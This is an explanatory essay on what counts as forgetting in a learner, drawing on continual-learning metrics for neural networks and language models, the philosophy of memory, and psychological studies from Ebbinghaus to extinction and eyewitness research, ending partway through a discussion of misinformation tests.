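# Defining forgetting in a learner: loss of information and capabilities, as distinct from worse performance and from justified changes of belief

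## What is it for a learner to forget?

Forgetting is the loss of something that a learner had learned. Psychologists study it in people and animals, philosophers ask how a reasonable person's beliefs should change when memory fails, and computer scientists encounter it when they train a program on one set of data and then on another. Usually, forgetting is easy to recognize without a definition, as when a person could recite a poem last year and cannot now. It is harder to classify cases where the person can recite the whole poem after hearing the first line, refuses to recite it, or has found out that the remembered version was a misprint. Anyone who wants to measure forgetting, or to compare how much two programs forget, has to decide whether such cases count.

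Research on neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights, made this question pressing. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the addition sums that contain a one, and then the sums that contain a two. As the network learned the twos, it stopped giving the right answers to the ones. Much of the work on continual learning, which is learning from a stream of data or tasks that changes over time, has aimed to prevent this. Researchers needed a number to report, and many defined forgetting as the fall in score on the old task.

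A fall in score is easy to measure, but it may not be what people mean by forgetting. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) write that decades of study have produced no unified definition, and their project's web page calls this a major difficulty for the field. The paper is a preprint, first released in November 2025 and in its third version by February 2026, and no journal or conference version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. It proposes that a learner forgets when training on its own predictions would, on average, shift those predictions. Before giving this formal definition, the paper sets out criteria that any definition should meet, and one can accept or reject them without taking a view on the formula.

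### Learner, state and capability

A learner here is anything that has an internal state that changes with observations and that produces predictions or actions, such as a person, a rat in a maze or a spam filter. The state is everything the learner carries from one moment to the next. In a person, this means memories and habits. In a neural network, it means the weights and any running figures the training procedure keeps. A program that learns a game by playing it may also store past moves and their results as part of its state. An update is a change of state in response to an observation. A prediction is what the state produces in answer to a question, often a set of probabilities instead of a single answer. The learner's predictive distribution is the whole set of probabilities that its state assigns to future observations and outputs.

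Sanati and colleagues write the update as Z_t ~ u(Z_{t−1}, X_t, Y_t), where the update rule u produces the learner's state at time t, Z_t, from its previous state, the new observation X_t and its own output Y_t. The ~ means that the update can involve chance. A separate function, f, takes the state and an observation and returns a prediction. The notation is deliberately minimal. It applies to a network that fits curves to data, a program that generates images and a program that picks actions for reward, and it has no terms for a "task" or a "training set". Many learners, including people, get their experience without such divisions.

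Performance is how well the learner does on a given task, at a given time, with given prompts or cues. Capability is what the learner can do in its present state under suitable conditions, whether or not a particular test brings it out. A pianist playing a badly tuned piano performs poorly but still has the capability to play well. Hidden knowledge is knowledge that remains in the learner's state but that the usual test fails to bring out. Information loss is a change of state after which something the earlier state carried can no longer be recovered from the new one.

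A learner's state can change without any loss, though. Two neural networks can have the same internal units in a different order, with different weights in every position, and still give identical answers to every question. Training could in principle take a network from one arrangement to the other, and it would be odd to say that the network had forgotten anything. Sanati and colleagues cite such symmetries as a reason to look at a learner's predictions rather than its raw parameters.

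### A learner that predicts a coin

For example, a program might record the tosses of one coin, with a count of heads and a count of tails as its entire state. The probability it gives to heads is the heads count divided by the total. Both counts start at 1, as if it had already seen one head and one tail, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first toss. This starting assumption, called its prior, is equivalent to treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After seven heads and three tails, the counts are 8 and 4, and the program gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3.

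Now the coin lands tails. The counts go to 8 and 5, and the program's probability of heads drops to 8/13, about 62 percent. This update is justified because it moves in the direction the evidence supports, by the amount one toss warrants. All the earlier tosses still count in full. Yet a scorer could record a decline, because if the coin actually lands heads two times in three, the program was exactly right before this tail and is slightly wrong after it.

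The program does lose some information about the past. From the counts 8 and 5 alone, nobody can tell whether the previous counts were 8 and 4 or 7 and 5. This loss is harmless as long as the coin's bias stays fixed, because the order of past tosses then doesn't help predict future ones. So the claim that the program lost nothing is true only if it means that the program lost nothing relevant to future tosses. If the coin wore down with use, order would matter, and a program that kept only totals would lose useful information with nearly every toss.

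Suppose a fault in the program halves its counts of 8 heads and 4 tails, to 4 and 2. The probability of heads is still 2/3, so a test on the next toss shows no difference. But half of the evidence is gone, and the program now treats its estimate as if it came from six tosses instead of twelve. If the next three tosses are tails, the damaged program has counts of 4 and 5, gives heads a probability of 4/9 and bets on tails. An undamaged copy has counts of 8 and 7, gives heads a probability of 8/15 and still bets on heads.

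A tester could have found the fault without any new tosses by asking each program for the probability of three heads in a row. Both programs raise their estimate after each imagined head. The undamaged one multiplies 8/12 by 9/13 by 10/14 and gets 30/91, about 33 percent. The damaged one multiplies 4/6 by 5/7 by 6/8 and gets 5/14, about 36 percent. Its answer is higher because it has less evidence, so each imagined head changes its estimate more. The loss affected the damaged program's predictions from the start, but not its prediction for the next toss, which is the one most testers would think to check.

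The loss doesn't have to make performance worse, either. If someone had secretly swapped the coin for one that favours tails, the damaged program would have adapted sooner than the intact one and scored higher on any ordinary measure.

The last change again starts from counts of 8 heads and 4 tails. It swaps the two output labels, so the program prints "tails" wherever it would have printed "heads", and vice versa. On a coin that lands heads two times in three, a program that always bets on the likelier side won two thirds of its bets before the swap and wins one third after it. Its counts have not changed, so swapping the labels back restores its old performance without any new tosses. A program that had lost its counts would have to observe the coin again.

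So for a coin with a true bias of 2/3, the program's score on predicting the next toss is a misleading measure of all three changes. The score falls slightly when the program learns something, stays the same when it loses half its evidence, and drops sharply when it loses nothing.

### Four criteria for a definition

Sanati and colleagues ask four things of an account of forgetting. In plain words:

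1. It should measure the loss of learned information, and leave success at a task out of it.
2. It should not confuse loss with incorrect outputs, or with updates that the evidence justifies.
3. It should count lost abilities as well as lost data.
4. It should treat forgetting as a property of the learner, and not of the environment.

Some of the wording of these criteria changed between versions. The first abstract located forgetting in the learner's predictive distribution "over future experiences", and the later one drops those words. "Induced futures", the early name for what a learner expects to come, mostly gives way to "predictive distribution", and "consistency" becomes "self-consistency". These changes are largely in vocabulary, but the later abstract also reports a proof that exact Bayesian inference allows a learner to adapt without forgetting. Bayesian inference revises probabilities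 in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence, and the coin program follows this rule whenever it adds one to a count. The proof strengthens the demand about justified updates by showing that at least one kind of learner can change its mind as often as the data require without forgetting.

The coin example gives one reason to keep task success out of the definition. Another is that a score on an old task combines gains and losses. Suppose a student of Italian takes up Latin, loses ten Italian words for lack of practice, and can now guess twelve others from their Latin roots. The student's score on an Italian vocabulary test rises by two. Researchers call the effect of later learning on earlier tasks backward transfer, usually when it is an improvement, and here it hides the loss of ten words. If we defined forgetting by the test score, we would have to conclude that the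 student forgot nothing, or even a negative amount.

The requirement that a definition not count incorrect outputs or justified updates as forgetting is probably the easiest of the criteria to agree with and the hardest to apply. It covers two mistakes, which are avoided in different ways. To see that the program with the crossed labels has not forgotten, an observer only has to examine its internal state instead of its printed answer. To see that the program that saw a tail has not forgotten, the observer needs a standard for how much one tail should change the prediction of a learner with those counts. For a coin, Bayes' rule supplies the standard, and the calculation takes a few seconds. For a large neural network, nobody can do the exact calculation, and people disagree about what the network should have concluded from its data.

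Lost abilities have their own criterion because a learner may have no stored items to lose. The coin program never recorded individual tosses, so the halved program did not forget any particular toss. It lost the ability to hold its estimate through three contrary results. Most of what a neural network learns is likewise an ability rather than a stored item. A network that recognises handwritten digits can lose the ability to recognise digits that were not in its training data, and Sanati and colleagues count this as forgetting. A definition based only on whether particular training examples are retained would exclude it.

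The last requirement, that forgetting be a change in the learner, mostly keeps us from counting changes in the world as forgetting. If someone swaps the coin, the program's bets start to fail, though nothing inside the program has changed. Halving the program's counts, however, removes the same evidence whichever coin is in use. Forgetting can therefore happen even when the task never changes. Sanati and colleagues accept this, and describe forgetting as a fundamental property of learning rather than a fault that appears only when the data shift.

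The environment can still cause forgetting, since what a learner meets next affects how much it loses. In one of the group's own experiments, a small network learned to sort points into classes, and their measure of its propensity to forget jumped abruptly when training moved on to new classes. This is consistent with the criterion, which only requires that we look at the learner to decide whether forgetting has happened.

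The criteria and the definition are not quite neutral, because the group wrote them together and the phrase "learned information" already favours a theory that treats forgetting as lost information. A company that sells a translation program might object that its customers care about translations, so a loss that never affects a translation doesn't need a name. That is a fair reason to measure performance, but a weaker reason to call a lower score forgetting. The company would also want to know whether a bad week of translations calls for a corrected setting or months of retraining, and it cannot learn that from the score.

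The criteria can also conflict. Suppose the coin program encrypts its counts and then loses the key. A patient codebreaker could still recover the 8 and the 4, so strictly speaking the information is all there. But the program can do no better than 1/2 on the next toss, so it has lost the ability. Sanati and colleagues lean towards ability. They define forgetting through the predictions the learner can actually make, and they grant that their theory doesn't cover parts of the state that never influence a prediction. That choice makes the case of the crossed labels awkward, because there the printed predictions also change, even though the counts don't.

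## Does a fall in correct answers measure forgetting?

Researchers usually report the fall in a network's accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly. After each task, they test the network on all the tasks so far and compare the new scores with the old ones. The two standard formulas differ in which old score they use.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use the score from just after the network learned the task. They write R_{i,j} for the accuracy on task j once the network has finished task i. With T tasks in all, backward transfer is

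BWT = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}), summed over i = 1 to T − 1.

Each term in the average is the network's final accuracy on a task minus its accuracy just after learning that task. A positive average means that later learning improved accuracy on earlier tasks, and they call a large negative average catastrophic forgetting.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, use the best earlier score instead. If a_{l,j} is the accuracy on task j after task l, then the forgetting of task j after task k is

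f_j^k = max a_{l,j} − a_{k,j}, with the maximum over all l before k.

In their example, a network's accuracy on its first task goes from 70 percent to 80, then 60, then 50 as it learns three more tasks. The loss is 20 points when measured by backward transfer, but 30 by the formula of Chaudhry and colleagues, because learning the second task had improved the network's grasp of the first and that improvement was lost too. The larger figure seems right, since a learner can also forget what it learned later.

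Using the best score tends to overstate forgetting, though, because scores fluctuate and the best of several is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose a learner always has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly. If it takes five tests of 100 fresh questions each, the best of its first four scores will on average be four to five points above its fifth, and the formula will count that gap as forgetting.

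Both scores also depend on how much the learner had learned in the first place. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks of recognizing rotated handwritten digits, with no protection against forgetting. Its backward transfer was −0.08 when it saw each task's examples once and −0.40 when it went over them five times. The figures imply that the network had reached only about 60 percent on each task before moving on after a single pass, against about 80 percent after five, so the difference in scores doesn't by itself show that practice made forgetting five times worse. A network that learned nothing would score as having forgotten nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore report a second number, intransigence, which is how far the network falls short on a new task compared with a reference network that had all the data at once.

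The number of correct answers also depends on the form of the test. Chaudhry and colleagues consider a network that learns the digits in pairs, from 0 and 1 to 8 and 9. A tester can say which pair an image comes from, so that the network chooses between only two digits, or can make it choose among all ten. With the same weights, the network may recognize a 0 on the easier test and miss it on the harder one. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the harder test because it is closer to practical use. That is a good reason if we want to know how the network will perform, but the measured amount of "forgetting" then depends partly on which test the tester chooses.

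### Ten answers lost and ten gained

Suppose a learner gets 70 of 100 questions right, studies something else, and takes the same test again. This time it misses 10 of those 70 but gets 10 of the other 30 right. The score is still 70, so backward transfer and Chaudhry and colleagues' measure are both zero, even though the learner now gets wrong one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly.

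As with the student of Italian, the change in score is only the difference between gains and losses. A learner that scores 70 out of 100 both times could have lost anywhere from 0 to 30 correct answers.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count losses and gains separately because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They study language models, which are networks that predict and generate text, during post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or a specialist. They ask a model the same questions before and after a stage of this training. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, BT, is the share that go from wrong to right. In the case above, both are 0.10.

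Most of their tests are multiple-choice, so some of the "lost" answers were only lucky guesses. If a program answers yes-or-no questions at random, and then does so again, a quarter of its answers will go from right to wrong. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. So if the model's accuracy is a, the share of questions it got right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They multiply this share, taken before training, by the model's error rate after training, and subtract the result:

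F_true = F − (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post), or zero if that is negative.

They also report a ceiling, the share of questions that the model really knew beforehand and so could forget:

F_max = (k × a_pre − 1)/(k − 1).

If the 100 questions had four options each, ten of the 70 right answers were lucky guesses. The correction for guessing is 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.03. Subtracting it shows that the learner forgot 7 percent of the questions, out of the 60 percent that it knew.

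In the paper's own worked example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent, so the raw loss is 10 percent if the model gained no answers. The share of lucky correct answers beforehand is 0.20/3, or about 0.067. Multiplying this by the error rate afterwards, 0.30, gives a correction of 0.02 and a corrected loss of 8 percent. The paper gives "about 6%", and the conference version by Harmon and colleagues (2026) keeps that figure. It looks like a slip in the example, and nothing suggests that it affects their results.

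A more serious weakness is that the formula itself corrects too little for lucky guesses. A learner might know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions, guess on the other 40 and get ten of those right. If it retakes the test without having changed, it guesses again on those ten questions and misses 7.5 of them on average. The formula subtracts only 3, because it applies the learner's overall error rate of 30 percent to questions on which the error rate is 75 percent. The unchanged learner therefore appears to have forgotten the answers to 4.5 percent of the questions.

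In practice, the error is probably smaller, because a language model often repeats the same guess. Intellect-2, a model that Harmon and colleagues suspect hardly changed during its last stage of training, has a corrected loss of 1.3 percent. If it had guessed afresh each time on four-option questions, the loss would have been about 3 percent. The conference version also reports a stricter count, which includes only questions on which two separate runs agree. For the unchanged learner above, this count would reduce the apparent loss to under 2 percent. The two counts correlate strongly across the tests, so the comparisons between models probably hold, but I would not read much into a loss of one or two points.

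### What the item-by-item count found

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into nearly 100 smaller ones. The conference version's appendix lists six more, all in mathematics. The models could reason at length before answering, and each test ran at least three times. The table gives a few overall results from the first version, as percentages of all questions after the correction for guessing.

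| Further training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specializing in code | Qwen2.5 Coder (7B) | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Specializing in mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math (7B) | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 Instruct (14B) | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a raw model | R1 Distill Llama (8B) | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from an assistant, little data | s1.1 (32B) | 3.9 | 6.2 |
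| Mathematical reasoning, from an assistant, much data | OpenMath2 (8B) | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The two instruction-following models come close to the imaginary case of ten lost and ten gained. Anyone who looked only at their average scores would conclude that almost nothing had happened. The averages also hide where the changes fell. The Llama model lost 25.3 percent of the questions on culture and gained 3.9, while in mathematics it lost 7.3 and gained 19.3. ("Culture" is a generous label for two tests, one on sports and one on recommending films.)

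Harmon and colleagues found smaller losses than the literature on continual learning had led them to expect. They call a loss below 10 percent low and one above 20 percent high, and most of the ordinary training methods produced low or moderate losses. Larger models generally forgot less. Reasoning training with little data changed few answers in either direction, apart from gains in mathematics. With a lot of data, the results varied too much for any one explanation. Training on a broad mix of subjects seemed to help. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training, which others had recommended, did not reliably reduce the losses.

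Harmon and colleagues warn that their figure for forgetting "need not imply that the model has lost/unlearned the underlying information." It may instead reflect a failure of elicitation, meaning that the test no longer brings out an answer the model still has. In their own checks, the coding models appeared to forget a lot when questions came in a plain chat format, but much of this forgetting disappeared when the prompt began with a few example questions and answers. Some models had put the right answer inside a piece of code where the marking program couldn't find it, and others replied with a number where the test required a letter. The conference version uses a second language model to find such answers, which made the worst outlier less extreme. These checks show that the measured amount of forgetting can vary greatly with the test, even when the model's weights are the same. Other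 researchers have tried more directly to recover hidden knowledge from networks.

The same doubt applies to the gains. Harmon and colleagues think much of the improvement came from models following instructions better, which let them answer correctly using information they already had. If so, both columns of the table mix changes in knowledge with changes in test-taking ability.

A model can also change in ways that its users notice but that a count of correct answers would miss. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of post-training in models of up to 80 billion parameters, found pronounced drift in the models' robustness and default behaviour as well as in their knowledge. Instruction tuning caused the most drift, while training on people's preferences caused less and sometimes restored part of what a model had lost. It is debatable whether a change in default behaviour is forgetting, since a model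 that has become wordier may still be able to be brief.

### Degrees of wrong

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, give the example of two networks that sort images into four classes. Each network ends with a step called softmax, which turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. For an image that belongs to the first class, the networks give

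- A: 0.48, 0.49, 0.02, 0.01
- B: 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15

Both choose the wrong class and score zero. But A misses by a hair, while B puts the true class last.

Anwar and colleagues propose six measures to tell such cases apart. One is the probability of the true class, which is 0.48 for A and 0.05 for B. Another, the confusion margin, is 1 plus that probability minus the highest probability the network gives to any class, which is 0.99 for A and 0.35 for B. Three use the rank of the true class, and the last is a rescaled logarithm of its probability. None requires extra training.

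They then trained a network on small photographs of 100 kinds of object, in five batches of 20 kinds, and let it review some of the earlier pictures. When a new batch began, accuracy on the first 20 kinds fell to almost zero within a few passes through the data, while the confusion margin and the rank score declined slowly. In 31 cases the network got every picture of some kind wrong, but the confusion margin still varied across those cases, with the middle half of its values between 0.32 and 0.50 and the highest at 0.85. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign of how much knowledge remains.

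That reading is doubtful. In about three quarters of the same cases, the average probability of the true class was 0.01 or less. When that probability is close to zero, the confusion margin is just 1 minus the network's highest probability, so it measures how confident the network is in its mistake. A less confident network may have no more information about the right answer than a confident one. The rank score has a similar problem. Its median of 0.65 puts the true class about 36th out of 100, which is better than chance. But after two batches the network has been trained on only 40 classes, and if it ranks the other 60 at the bottom, even a class it has completely forgotten will come about 40th.

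A gradual score is still useful during training. Anwar and colleagues let the network review most often the classes whose scores were changing fastest. On a harder set of 200 classes, this reduced forgetting from 55.0 to 47.3 percentage points with a version of the rank score, and to 49.1 with accuracy. The network's ordinary training loss, which is also a gradual score, reduced it to 46.2, although with more variation between runs. Accuracy therefore gave most of the benefit on this set. The choice of score mattered more with the original 100 classes. There, accuracy reduced forgetting only from 53.2 to 50.7 points, while the same rank score reduced it to 44.5. Anwar and colleagues still used accuracy to measure how much forgetting they had prevented.

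### Can a learner forget something false?

All of these measures, including the gradual ones, need an answer key. That requirement fits one common use of "forget". If I say that Anna forgot that the shop was closed, I imply that it was closed. "Forget that" normally introduces a truth, so it would be odd to say that somebody forgot that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

People can still lose false beliefs. A pupil who once thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia may, twenty years later, have no idea what the capital is. The pupil has lost that belief from memory in the same way they would have lost a true one. In English, we can't describe this loss with "forgot that", but we can say that the pupil forgot what they used to think.

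A test score can rise because a learner has forgotten false beliefs. Suppose a learner takes a test of 100 four-option questions. It knows 60 of the answers, has false beliefs about 20 and guesses the other 20, getting five right, so it scores 65. It then loses only its false beliefs. It now has to guess on 40 questions, and if it gets ten right, as expected by chance, it scores 70. An item-by-item comparison would count the five extra right answers as backward transfer, not as a result of forgetting. The correction for guessing doesn't help, because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, and so ignores false beliefs. Yet one of the benchmarks that Harmon and colleagues use, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods.

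A learner can even become more accurate by forgetting something true. A juror who correctly remembers that the accused had quarrelled with the victim may lean towards a guilty verdict. If the accused is innocent, forgetting the quarrel may lead the juror to the right verdict.

The correct answer can also change. When Myanmar moved its capital from Yangon to Naypyidaw in the mid-2000s, people who hadn't heard the news began to get a quiz question about the country's capital wrong, even if they had forgotten nothing.

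These cases matter to philosophers because some of them think forgetting can be good. Kourken Michaelian argues in *The Epistemology of Forgetting* (2011), against the usual view that forgetting is simply a failure, that any finite mind must forget in a certain pattern for its memory to work well. Clearing out "clutter" improves its beliefs as a whole, and psychological research suggests that people forget in roughly this way. Matthew Frise, in *Forgetting* (2018), describes this view as placing normal forgetting between the extremes of forgetting too much and remembering too much. Clutter can be true, like the number of a hotel room from ten years ago, so someone who forgets it will answer fewer questions about hotel rooms correctly but perhaps do better at everything else.

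Michaelian's claim about how well people forget makes sense even if it is false, which counts against any definition on which forgetting means getting worse. Under such a definition, beneficial forgetting would be a contradiction in terms, and nobody would need evidence to reject the claim. Basu argues in *The Importance of Forgetting* that we also have a stake in what others forget about us. A loss can evidently be good for one purpose and bad for another, so it seems better to define the loss before judging it.

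### Knowledge, belief or access

What is it, then, that a person who forgets has lost? There are at least three candidates, and each calls for a different test.

Suppose first that forgetting is the loss of knowledge. Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires at least that it is true and that you believe it with good reason. Nobody can then forget a falsehood, which explains why "forgot that Sydney is the capital of Australia" sounds wrong. This account suits a score of correct answers best, and it explains why the score should be corrected for guessing, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge. However, people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A quiz contestant who knows that the capital is Canberra may stop believing it when a normally reliable friend insists on Sydney. When Myanmar moved its capital, people who had known the old one but missed the news no longer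 knew what the capital was, because their belief had become false. The definition therefore needs a further condition about how the knowledge was lost, which a comparison of two scores doesn't show.

If forgetting is the loss of belief, false beliefs count too, and the tester can compare the learner's answers before and after without an answer key. In the case of ten lost and ten gained, the learner got 20 questions wrong both times. On 12 of them, it may have switched from one wrong answer to another. Harmon and colleagues would class all 20 as answers the model never acquired, whereas measuring lost belief would require looking at the 12. Counting all changed answers removes the bias towards truth, but it also includes every mistake the learner corrected for good reason, which makes it harder to tell forgetting from learning.

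The remaining candidate defines forgetting as loss of access. A man who can't think of a neighbour's name says that he has forgotten it, and an hour later he remembers it. He was right if forgetting is loss of access, but not if the name has to be gone from his memory. Ordinary English allows both descriptions. On the access account, an accuracy score is a fair measure of forgetting, provided that the tester reports which cues the learner had. The warning by Harmon and colleagues about elicitation then matters much less, because a failure of elicitation would simply be forgetting. But forgetting would also come and go with the wording of the question. The coding models that Harmon and colleagues tested would have forgotten a good deal when asked in a chat format, and remembered much of it after seeing a few examples, with no change to their weights in between. That is hard to reconcile with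 the requirement of Sanati and colleagues that forgetting be a property of the learner.

Counting correct answers doesn't work well for skills, since an ability to swim is neither true nor false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes procedural memory, which seems to underlie knowing how to do things, as importantly different from memory for facts. It cites research suggesting that sophisticated skills can survive even when a person's memory for facts is badly damaged. Such a person would get a very low mark on a written quiz, while someone who had forgotten how to swim the breaststroke but could still explain it perfectly would get full marks.

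## What do studies of human and animal memory show about lost performance?

Psychologists cannot observe a person's memories directly, so they infer them from what the person says or does. Since the 1880s they have found several ways to reveal memories that an ordinary test misses, but showing that a memory is gone has proved much harder.

### Learning the same thing twice

Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), imagines someone who learns a poem by heart, leaves it alone for half a year and can then recite only fragments. On a recall test, the poem would count as lost. Yet the person can relearn it faster than they first learned it, and faster than they could learn a new poem of the same length. The comparison with a new poem matters because someone who had only become better at learning poems would also take less time than they did at first.

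Ebbinghaus turned this into a measure called savings, which is the share of the original effort that the learner is spared the second time. If L is the time taken to learn something and R the time taken to relearn it, then

savings = 100 × (L − R)/L percent.

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, a saving of 5/25, or 20 percent. If relearning also took 25 repetitions, the saving would be zero.

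Ebbinghaus experimented only on himself. In 1879 and 1880 he learned rows of 13 meaningless syllables, usually eight rows at a sitting, until he could recite each row twice without a mistake. In 163 tests, he relearned the rows between 19 minutes and 31 days later. In one test, the rows took him 1,156 seconds to learn and 467 to relearn, a saving of 689 seconds. He ​divided this by 1,071 seconds, the original time minus the 85 seconds needed for the final recitations, to get a saving of 64.3 percent. His average savings were 58 percent after 19 minutes, 44 after an hour, 34 after a day, 25 after six days and 21 after a month.

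In some other tests, Ebbinghaus went over nearly mastered rows three or four times as often as he needed to. A day later, he could never recite one perfectly without first reading it again. If he had measured recall only by perfect recitation, he would have scored zero every time, even though he still saved some work in relearning the rows.

When Dros repeated the main experiment on himself, the savings followed a similar curve until the last interval. After 31 days, relearning took him only 9 percent less time, or 4 percent fewer repetitions. Murre and Dros also point out a weakness in the method. Someone who can learn a row in one attempt, but always forgets it within ten minutes, will need one attempt the next day too. The formula gives this person perfect savings and therefore no forgetting.

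Savings also don't show what the learner has kept. Relearning a poem quickly is good evidence that a person has kept something of it, but weaker evidence that they have kept the poem itself, because they may have kept most of its words or only its rhythm and rhymes.

### Rats that had learned the way

Learning can also fail to show in performance from the start. In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data, the third group did as well on day 12 as the group that had found food every day.

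Ormrod (2008) concludes, as Tolman did, that the third group had been learning the maze before day 11 without showing it, which Tolman called latent learning. If rats learned only from rewards, this group should have started learning on day 11 and taken many more days to catch up. A tester who compared the groups on day 10 would have badly underestimated what the unfed rats knew.

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, checked 48 introductory textbooks and lists among their persistent errors the claim that the experiment proves learning needs no reward at all. Rats might find it rewarding to explore a maze or to get out of it. Why the rats learned matters little for a definition of forgetting, because their scores depended on whether they had a reason to use what they knew. A fall in scores could therefore come from a loss of motive.

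### Words that come back with a cue

People taking a memory test usually have a motive to recall the words, but they still leave out words they know. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, analysed results from 929 high-school students in and around Toronto. The students listened once to a list of 12, 24 or 48 words, with each word or small group of words preceded by its category, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half of the students then wrote down the words they could remember on blank lines. The other half had the category names printed on their answer sheets.

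Both halves had heard the same recording under the same instructions, so any difference had to arise during the test. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students with the category names recalled about 35 words and those without recalled about 16, an increase of 19.8 words, or 126 percent.

Some of the extra words could have been guesses, since "weapons" might make anyone think of "bomb". Tulving and Pearlstone checked this against published norms of the words people think of when given a category. For any of their lists, the average chance of guessing a listed word was at most about 8 percent. Even a student who guessed once in each of the 48 categories would therefore get fewer than four words right on average.

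The students who had worked without category names also recalled more when they were given the names for a second attempt, except on the list of 12 words in three categories. The additional words must have been in memory during the first attempt. Tulving and Pearlstone call such words available but not accessible. A word is available if it is in memory, but whether it is accessible also depends on the cues.

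The students mostly missed whole categories at a time. Once they had recalled one word from a category, they recalled about as many others from it with the printed names as without, an average of 2.32 words per category either way. The names apparently helped them to recall a first word from a category, but made little difference to how many more they then recalled.

Access to a memory can change without any new cue from the experimenter. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment in which Tulving had people study a list of words and then tested their recall three times in a row. Only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests. If someone misses a word on the second test but recalls it on the third, the word must still have been in memory during the second.

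Tests that show people words and ask which ones they recognize can also miss words those people could recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they got every pair right twice. They then failed to recognize about 10 percent of the second words in the pairs. The first word of a pair had evidently been a better cue than the second word itself.

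### Two kinds of strength

In *A New Theory of Disuse and an Old Theory of Stimulus Fluctuation* (1992), Robert and Elizabeth Bjork give every memory two strengths. Storage strength is how well the person has learned something and connected it with other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment, and this alone determines whether the person can recall it. A childhood phone number may have high storage strength but low retrieval strength, while the reverse is probably true of where someone parked this morning.

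Under this theory, storage strength only grows. Retrieval strength falls as other memories compete, but more slowly when storage strength is high. Practice adds most to storage strength when the memory has become hard to retrieve. This would explain why people relearn an old phone number quickly, and why they usually remember material longer when they spread practice over several weeks than when they cram.

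However, the claim that storage strength never falls is an assumption. Researchers cannot check it with a recall test, because the result depends on retrieval strength. The assumption is hardest to believe for dementia, where brain cells die.

In *Learning Versus Performance* (2015), Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork reviewed decades of experiments. They define performance as what a teacher can observe during training or just after it, and learning as the lasting changes that support later use. They found that people can learn without performing any better, and can perform better while learning little.

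An experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) shows that the group that performs better soon after studying can perform worse later. Students read a passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered 81 percent of its ideas and the others 75 percent. After a week, the rereaders remembered 42 percent and the others 56 percent. If forgetting is the drop in score, the rereaders forgot 39 percentage points and the others 19. But part of the rereaders' early lead was probably never going to last, and one could argue that they had learned less to begin with.

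### Stopping for a good reason

When a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food stops coming, it presses less and less, which psychologists call extinction. The rat has good reason to stop, so this may be a justified update, with nothing forgotten. Someone who only counted the presses would mistake it for a lost habit.

Ivan Pavlov noticed that dogs partly regain an extinguished response after a rest. Mark Bouton and colleagues showed that a change of place can also restore such a response. In an experiment Bouton published with a colleague in 1983, rats learned in one box that a tone came before a shock. They then heard the tone without shocks, some in the same box and others in a different one, until they had largely stopped fearing it. The rats that had lost their fear in the different box feared the tone again when they were put back in the first. Later experiments found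 the same effect for lever-pressing.

Bouton concludes that extinction mostly adds a second lesson and leaves the first in place. The rat learns that the tone is harmless in that setting, and its surroundings then affect which lesson it acts on. Bouton treats the passage of time as another change of surroundings, which would explain why the response returned in Pavlov's dogs. On this account, the response falls because the animal has learned something, and recovers because the animal fails to retrieve what it learned last. Someone who judged memory by counting responses would mistake the fall for a loss and the recovery for a gain.

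Extinction may not always work this way. In 2007, Jee Hyun Kim and Rick Richardson reported that fear extinguished in rats less than three weeks old did not return when the place changed. We would expect this if extinction had erased the fear, though it might still have returned under some other test.

The same problem arises with eyewitnesses. In a short essay in *Forgetting* (Davis, Loftus and colleagues, 2007), Elizabeth Loftus considers a person who sees a car go through a red light, later hears another witness call the light green, and then says it was green. The memory of the red light may have changed or become harder to reach, or the person may still remember red but have decided to trust the other witness.

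Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza designed a test to separate these possibilities. In one version, people see a stop sign and then read that it was a yield sign. The tester asks whether they saw a stop sign or a no-parking sign. Since the yield sign is not an option, people who merely accepted what they read should choose the stop sign as often as people who never read the correction.

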